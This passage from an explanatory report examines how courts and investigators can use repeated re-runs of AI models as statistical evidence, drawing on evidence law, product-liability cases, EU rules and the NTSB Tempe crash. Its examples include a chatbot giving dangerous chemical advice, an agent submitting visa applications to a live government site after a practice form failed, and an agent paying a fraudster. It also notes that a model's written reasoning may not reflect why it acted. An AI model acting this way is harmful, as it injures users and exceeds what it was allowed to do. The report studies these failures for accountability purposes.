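| Group's prompts, old model, group's definition | 40% |
| Switch to the current model | 20% |
| Switch to the developer's definition | 10% |
| Switch to ordinary messages on the same subject | 2% |
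| Include messages on all subjects | 0.1% |

The update and the definition each account for a factor of 2, the choice of prompts for a factor of 5, and the denominator for a factor of 20. The first three factors could change if the investigator made the switches in a different order. For example, the update might have reduced failures more on the group's prompts than on ordinary ones. It's therefore worth testing the main combinations rather than just one sequence of switches.

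In 2025 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, cooperated by testing how readily each other's models would help with dangerous tasks, according to a Guardian report excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests*. Opponents in court have less reason to cooperate, but a judge can make them share evidence. Once the publishers' experts had the same 20 million conversations as OpenAI's experts, the two sides apparently found similar rates of verbatim copying. Much of the remaining argument about the rate concerns conversations missing from the sample.

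## Can a failure rate prove what caused one particular harm?

Even an undisputed failure rate describes many runs, while a lawsuit is usually about one harm. Lawyers call figures "naked statistical evidence" when they show how common a kind of event is but nothing ties them to the particular case. Courts are reluctant to decide cases on such evidence alone, even when it makes a claim very likely. A logged AI failure avoids part of this problem because the log identifies which system produced the output.

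### The bus and the stadium

The best-known ruling is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). A woman driving in Winthrop one night in 1941 swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. She couldn't say whose bus it was. Rapid Transit had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable had a bus starting the route 15 minutes earlier. The court still ruled against her, because a private or chartered bus could have been responsible. It held that the judge or jury must actually believe a claim, and that it isn't enough for the "mathematical chances" to "somewhat favor" it.

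Smith offered no statistics, but later writers added some. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) discusses a version in which a blue bus runs someone down, and the only evidence about its owner is that the defendant operates four-fifths of the town's blue buses. A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Although 80% is well above 50%, most lawyers think this plaintiff should lose.

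*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar puzzle about gatecrashers. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was in the crowd, so there is a 99% chance that he didn't pay. A video of John climbing the fence would be enough to win the case, even if such videos were wrong 1% of the time. The ticket count doesn't seem to be enough, and it would support the same verdict against everyone there, including the ten who paid.

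Refusing to rely on the figures leads to more mistakes. If the defendant's buses caused 80 of 100 such accidents, a court that always rejects the claim will be wrong 80 times, and a court that always accepts it will be wrong 20 times. Shaviro therefore argues, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, that a concern about injustice favours the plaintiff. Tribe answers that all 20 mistakes would fall on the same company. A company that owned four-fifths of the buses would pay for all the unexplained accidents, however carefully it drove.

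### What seems to be missing

Tribe also points out that if a plaintiff offers only background figures and can't explain why she has nothing better, a court could reasonably conclude that the true probability is below 50%. And if background figures were enough, plaintiffs would have no reason to look for better evidence.

After an AI incident, the developer often has the better evidence. A plaintiff who has no access to the model has a good reason to rely on a published benchmark, and Tribe allows that statistics might then be enough. A developer has no such reason to offer only a low average failure rate over all its traffic when it has the log and the exact model.

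Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that people find the evidence in such cases lacking because it has no causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness saw a red taxi cause a crash, the taxi's colour would explain why the witness believes it was red. The share of red taxis in town has no such connection with the crash.

Statistics can be causally connected to a particular case. Suppose a company's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population, and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection, so Thomson counts the difference as evidence that the company discriminated against that applicant.

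Re-runs of the incident prompt on the model snapshot involved are much more like the hiring figures than the taxi count, because the same weights and input would explain both the failures in the re-runs and the failure in the log. A failure rate for chatbots in general, or for a later version of the model, has a much weaker connection to the logged failure, if any.

Enoch and colleagues offer a different test, which they call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. Relying on an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time carries the same 30% chance of error as relying on the Blue Bus Company's 70% market share. But the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus if another company's bus had caused the harm, while the market share would have been the same whoever caused it. A finding based only on market share is therefore insensitive.

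They don't think courts should accept more mistakes for the sake of this distinction, and they would choose the more accurate legal system for their own children. Their practical argument is about incentives. If courts convicted people on attendance figures, buying a ticket would barely change John's chance of punishment, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter him from climbing the fence.

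A developer is in a better position than John because it can lower its model's failure rate by fixing the model, so liability based on that rate would reward care. Liability based on an industry-wide rate would not, since one developer's care barely changes that rate.

Philosophers still disagree about the right test. Michael Pardo prefers safety, which roughly requires that a finding could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his criticisms and doubt that safety has much value here.

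### What a rate can prove about a logged output

In an invented example, a chatbot tells a user that it's safe to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The log contains the advice, so her lawyers don't need statistics to identify the chatbot. (The bus problem would apply if there were no log and the only evidence was that most people in her office used this chatbot.) The developer had recently added an instruction to keep answers short and leave out routine warnings. In re-runs of similar questions, the chatbot gives the dangerous advice 3% of the time with the instruction and 1% without it.

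The 3% failure rate is strong evidence on whether the product is defective. Tribe sets aside cases where the legal issue is statistical, such as a company's market share or the randomness of jury selection. Whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice too often is arguably another such issue. The finding would also be sensitive, because re-runs of a safer chatbot would have produced fewer failures.

Foreseeability depends partly on how hard the failure was to find. With a 3% failure rate, 100 runs before release would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. But re-runs after an injury don't show that the developer should have thought to test questions about cleaning products, so lawyers would also want its earlier test plans and user complaints.

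The rates are much weaker evidence that the new instruction caused this particular answer. Thomson describes a case in which two men independently shoot at a third man, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose gun it came from. The chance that the first man fired it is 95%, but a jury that convicted him of murder on that basis would be right only by luck. Similarly, about a third of the chatbot's failures would probably have happened without the instruction, and the two rates don't show whether the user's was one of them.

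The transcript might contain evidence that the instruction caused the failure in this run, such as written reasoning in which the model gives the instruction as its reason for leaving out a warning. However, written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model did something. A failure rate also can't show that the advice caused the injury, because the user might have mixed the products before reading the answer.

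### Where courts already accept failure rates

Courts have accepted failure rates most readily as evidence that a product is defective. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered pacemakers with a component that could deteriorate and drain the battery early. The manufacturer had recommended replacing them, and German health insurers wanted it to pay the costs. Nobody had shown that the removed pacemakers were faulty. The court ruled that if products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault.

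The ruling relied on how vulnerable patients with these implants are and how much harm a failure could do, so it may not extend to an app that occasionally ruins a photograph. It also set no threshold, which matters for language models because almost every model has some chance of producing a harmful answer. In one respect, its reasoning fits AI better than pacemakers, since every copy of a model snapshot has exactly the same weights.

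*United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned wheels that broke on some of the company's pickup trucks. The government wanted General Motors to notify the owners. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the government could prove a defect by showing a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, without identifying the engineering fault. The number had to be more than trivial, judged by the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

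This approach suits AI models because even their developers often can't locate the cause of a failure in the weights. The court also counted failures caused by owners' foreseeable misuse, and it let General Motors try to show that some owners had overloaded their trucks more than anyone could expect. A developer could make a similar argument about users who work hard to get around a model's safety training. But the case concerned a duty to warn owners, so the government didn't have to prove what had caused any particular crash.

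*Gee v DePuy* (2018) shows how a claim can fail on a comparison of failure rates. More than 300 patients sued over a metal-on-metal hip implant. The High Court in London asked whether the implant was materially more likely to need replacing within ten years than the alternatives available when it came onto the market in 2002, and the judge found that the patients hadn't proved it was. One difficulty was that surgeons became more willing to replace metal hips after public warnings about them, which raised the replacement rate whether or not the implants had become any worse.

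The choice of 2002 matters for AI because a two-year-old model may look much worse than current ones. Under the approach in *Gee*, the fair comparison would be with models available when the developer released it. Re-runs also avoid the problem with the surgeons, because investigators can use the same prompts and grader for every model.

The English ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) depended partly on how often real users would see an AI model fail. Getty complained that Stability's image generator sometimes produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. Getty's side had produced such pictures in experiments, but the judge also wanted to know whether ordinary users in Britain would get them. She found limited trade mark infringement by early versions but could not say how often it had happened. She rejected the claims about two later versions because there was no evidence that any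 user in Britain had generated a watermark with them.

### From two rates to a probability of causation

Courts in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals have long faced the question that the cleaning-products example raises. A substance increases the frequency of a disease that also occurs without it, and one patient wants compensation. Epidemiologists divide the rate with exposure by the rate without it to get the relative risk, RR. The probability that the exposure caused a particular case is then

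(RR − 1)/RR

For the chatbot, RR is 3%/1%, or 3, so the probability that the instruction caused the dangerous answer is 2/3, or 67%. In 1,000 runs with the instruction, we would expect 30 failures, 10 of which would have happened anyway, so the instruction accounts for the other 20. The probability is above 50% whenever RR is more than 2. Some American courts therefore look for a doubling of the risk, as a federal appeals court did in 1995 in the *Daubert* litigation over a morning-sickness drug.

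The formula depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction differs between the two sets of runs | Another change, such as a new filter, may explain the increase |
| The grader makes no mistakes | If it wrongly flags 0.5% of outputs in both sets, the true rates are about 2.5% and 0.5%, and the probability is 80% |
| The instruction never prevents a failure | The probability is higher than 67% |
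| The user's question is like the average question in the test | The probability for this user may be much higher or lower |
| The measured rates are exact | The true probability may be on the other side of 50% |

Chance alone creates a lot of uncertainty. With 30 failures in 1,000 runs of one version and 10 in 1,000 runs of the other, the 95% interval for RR is about 1.5 to 6.1, which gives a probability of causation between 32% and 84%. That range includes 50%, so the test doesn't show whether the instruction was more likely than not the cause. If the observed rates stayed at 3% and 1%, it would take about 3,100 runs of each version to raise the lower limit to 50%.

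An AI investigator can re-run the user's own question many times, whereas an epidemiologist can't keep giving a patient the same drug to see how often the disease appears. Suppose the model fails on that question in 12% of runs with the instruction and 10% without it. The RR is then 1.2, and the probability that the instruction caused this user's answer falls from 67% to 17%. The 67% may still be right on average across users, but it's a poor estimate for this user's case.

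Even re-running the exact question doesn't remove all the uncertainty about whether her answer would have been safe without the instruction, because that depends on the particular random draws used to generate it. If the developer had recorded those draws, it could repeat the run without the instruction. But after the first word that differed from the original answer, the remaining draws would apply to different choices, so the result would be little better than another sample.

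### Admitting re-runs in American courts

In US federal courts, an expert witness would normally present a failure rate under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably. Judges often ask whether others can test the method and whether it has a known error rate. Repeated sampling does well on both criteria if the expert publishes the prompts, counts and grading rules.

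The opposing side would probably argue that the test conditions didn't match those of the incident. American courts generally admit an experiment meant to recreate an event only if its conditions were substantially similar to those of the event. A test of a newer model through the API, without the app's system prompt, might fail that requirement no matter how many runs it included.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York probate case, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses. The judge put the same investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, all around $950,000, which the judge considered a reason to doubt Copilot's reliability. Three runs can prove that the output varies, but they are little evidence of how often it is wrong by an amount that matters.

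Federal rule-makers have considered a separate rule for AI, known as proposed Rule 707. The draft published for comment in August 2025, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, many commenters considered "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in most cases, but it decided to consult technology experts before going further.

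The proposal's future is doubtful. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee also declined to recommend action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the wider project. In an abstract posted by Solum (2026) in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment.

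Rule 707's failure would matter less for re-runs than it might seem, because the rule is about AI output that a party wants the court to believe, such as a facial-recognition match. The injured user offers the chatbot's advice as an example of a failure, not as the truth about cleaning products. But a party that offers an AI grader's verdicts does want the court to believe them. If an expert relies on those verdicts, Rule 702 already applies, as Furman's report explains. Bellin thinks the real gap in the current rules is testimony from non-experts, such as a police officer who reports that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

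The committee's draft note is still a useful checklist. Under it, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the AI process in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the process. The note also mentions that convincing validation tests and a low error rate might replace an expert in exceptional cases. A party could therefore use repeated sampling to defend an AI tool as well as to attack one.

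### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries must put a new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally, but not for purely financial losses.

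Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives them two kinds of help. First, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include the log and the developer's own test results. The directive doesn't clearly entitle a claimant to run the model, so courts may have to decide whether a developer must allow re-runs or carry them out.

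The other help comes from presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
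| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

Both sides could use failure rates to argue over these presumptions. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of re-runs, the user could argue that a defect is at least likely and that poisoning by fumes is the kind of harm it typically causes. The developer could respond with re-runs showing that the chatbot fails just as often on the same question without the alleged defect. The developer could not avoid liability simply by refusing to disclose its own tests, because the court would then presume a defect.

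The directive's preamble also adopts the reasoning of *Boston Scientific*, so a court can find a product defective because others in the same production series were. A product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later. Manufacturers normally have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be hard to argue for a failure that 100 runs would probably have uncovered.

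The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. The older directive, under which the court decided *Boston Scientific*, still covers earlier products, so people harmed by a model released before that date can't rely on the new presumptions.

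## How does a finding based on a rate differ from an account of one event?

Accident boards start from a single event rather than a rate. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a useful example for AI investigations. It concerns a death caused partly by software misinterpreting sensor data.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, whom the board calls the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

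| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
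| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about hard braking after false alarms.

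The operator told investigators she had been using a tablet to report problems with the software. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. They ruled out fatigue, drugs, lack of training and mechanical faults.

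The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

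Much of the evidence about Uber came from outside the car. The company had no dedicated safety manager, rarely reviewed the videos of its operators, and had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash. It had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

### Rates inside a single-event investigation

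Accident boards already use data about more than one event. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency conducts safety research studies as well as accident investigations. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports a talk in which NTSB official Warren Randolph stressed the need to share data. In the Tempe investigation, the board drew on its own study of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes. Alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six of them. Even if those 15 crashes were a random sample, the interval for that share would be 20% to 64%.

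The board also collected fleet records. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company had records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, and none of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian.

The investigation included something close to re-runs, in which Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on and varied the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. A confidence interval around 17 in 20 would be wrong, because Volvo chose the versions to cover a range of possibilities and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the simulation supports the board's conclusion that turning off the braking had removed a layer of protection.

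### Why board reports stay out of damages suits

Under the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. This rule suits the board's proceedings, which have no opposing parties. The board's conclusions haven't faced the challenges they would meet at a trial, and a jury might defer to them anyway. Investigators also depend on companies like Uber for data, and those companies would have less reason to be candid if plaintiffs could quote the report.

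The facts that investigators collect are harder to classify as admissible or inadmissible. According to CSH Law, a law firm, courts admit at most the factual portions of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, and never the board's opinion on probable cause. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite an argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

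A similar law for an AI board would probably keep its measured failure rates out of damages suits. If the court gave both sides access to the model snapshot, their experts could rerun the test, so the exclusion would matter less than it does for a car crash.

### What each kind of finding can do

| | Account of one event | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How this harm came about, including people's decisions | Whether the outcome was typical, and which tested changes affect it |
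| What it predicts | That similar conditions could lead to similar harm | How often the failure will occur under the stated conditions |
| How others can check it | Compare it with recordings, documents and witnesses | Repeat the runs |
| What remedy it supports | A change anywhere in the chain of events | A change whose effect investigators can measure |

The main argument for rates is that a single record can't show whether an outcome was typical or lucky, as with the research model's retreat in the Claude incidents. The Tempe investigation has the same gap. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but it usually checked videos only after someone reported a problem, and it recorded only the violations. Those records can't show whether 5% or 50% of operators watched their phones.

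How common the operator's behavior was affects how much of the blame belongs with the operator and how much with the company. If half of the operators did the same thing, replacing this one would have achieved very little. Uber could have estimated the rate by reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen recordings. It could then have repeated the review after adding cameras that chime when an operator looks away for several seconds.

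Rates can also show whether a fix works. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because the simulation tested several changes together in one scenario that the engineers already knew, it doesn't show which change mattered or how the software would handle other pedestrians.

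A fix can also make a different failure more common. Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash. Investigators should therefore measure a fix's side effects under the conditions in which people will use it.

The first argument for an account of one event is that it can explain how the failure happened. A rate can show that an instruction makes a failure more common without showing how. Ezell and colleagues recommend tracing a chain of causes that includes the agent's training and design, its circumstances, and its errors in understanding or deciding. One of their examples is a customer support agent that gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. No number of re-runs with a working connection would reproduce that failure,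 so someone would first have to notice the rejected request in the log.

Re-running a model also can't reveal that a company removed a safeguard outside the model. If investigators had tested only Uber's software, they might have found the problem with pedestrians, but they would not have learned about the missing second operator or the unwatched videos.

The Tempe figures also show how a rate can make a rare catastrophe look acceptable. Before the crash, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian would have put the rate below about 1 in 17,000 trips, by the rule of three. That limit is still compatible with three such crashes in the next 50,000 trips. The average covers many trips on which nobody crossed in front of the car, or an attentive operator was ready to brake. An investigator who knew how the software worked would have asked for the rate when someone crossed mid-block and the operator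 was looking away.

A weakness of narratives is that people can accept a plausible one without testing it. The board's claim that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash depends on how quickly people notice a pedestrian at night. The board supported this claim with research on drivers, sight lines and braking distances, but nobody measured how many attentive operators would have stopped in time. Investigators can usually run that kind of test on an AI model, so they have less excuse for leaving such a claim untested.

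### Proposals for AI investigation bodies

The Hugging Face attack prompted several proposals in 2026. A coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). An open letter published by Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate and to consider independent oversight. By September, experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

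Other proposals aim to get companies to report incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require high-risk incidents to be reported to the federal government, according to PYMNTS. A proposed framework in Utah would have companies in the state's AI testing programme pledge to publish investigation findings, much as the NTSB does, according to StateScoop.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a reporting process that the White House is designing. The process followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A reporting form could also include a field for the number of comparable runs, so that the 20 applications could be expressed as a rate.

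METR makes the clearest request for re-testing, asking investigators to try to reproduce the behaviour. According to The Decoder, it also wants them to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the root causes. Re-runs are the obvious way to answer both questions.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. They include independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules about what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to ensure that developers carry out their planned fixes. None of the seven requires re-running the model, yet a developer could make every promised change and still have a model that fails just as often. A regulator could check for this by requiring the same test before and after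 the fix.

### What a rate finding should state

A usable finding needs eight parts. The last column gives wording that would be too vague:

| Part | What to state | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | What a model must do for a run to count, including borderline cases | "Unsafe behaviour" |
| Snapshot | The version, instructions, settings and tools, and any difference from the incident | "The company's agent" |
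| Prompt neighborhood | The inputs, their weights and where each run starts | "Similar emails" |
| Runs | The number of failures, the total and any runs left out | "About a fifth of the time" |
| Interval | The limits, method and confidence level | "Plus or minus 5%" |
| Grader accuracy | Who graded the runs, and how often they erred or disagreed | "Experts reviewed the results" |
| Comparator | The rate for another version, model or person in the same test | "A major improvement" |
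| Limits | The claims that the test can't support | "More research is needed" |

Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent pays £84,000 to a fraudster who has impersonated a supplier. A finding based on re-runs might read:

> Investigators restarted snapshot 4.1 of the agent, with its original settings and simulated tools, from the moment it opened the fraudulent email. They counted any payment to the new account without an employee's confirmation as a failure. The agent failed in 66 of 300 runs, or 22% (95% Wilson interval 18% to 27%). With an added instruction to confirm changed bank details, it failed in 3 of 300, or 1% (0.3% to 2.9%). The difference was 21 percentage points (16 to 26). Two people graded all 600 runs and disagreed on four, which count as failures. The test used only this email, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. It also doesn't show why the agent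 made the original payment.

An account of the same event might read:

> At 4:52 p.m. on a Friday, the agent opened an email that gave new bank details for a building supplier. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that the sender's address differed by one letter from the address on file, but called this a typing error. Until February, a second employee had approved every change of bank details, but managers dropped that step to clear a backlog. At 4:55 the agent paid £84,000 to the new account. The bank sent a warning to an employee who had left the firm, and nobody read it until Monday. The probable cause was the agent's failure to confirm the new details. The firm contributed by removing the approval step and neglecting the bank's warnings.

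The account identifies two safeguards that the firm had lost, which re-running the agent would not have revealed. It also suggests another test, which is to correct the misspelled address and see whether the failure rate changes. The re-runs show that the new instruction helps a great deal, but the agent might still pay on almost 3% of attempts like this one. The firm should therefore add the instruction and bring back the second employee's approval.
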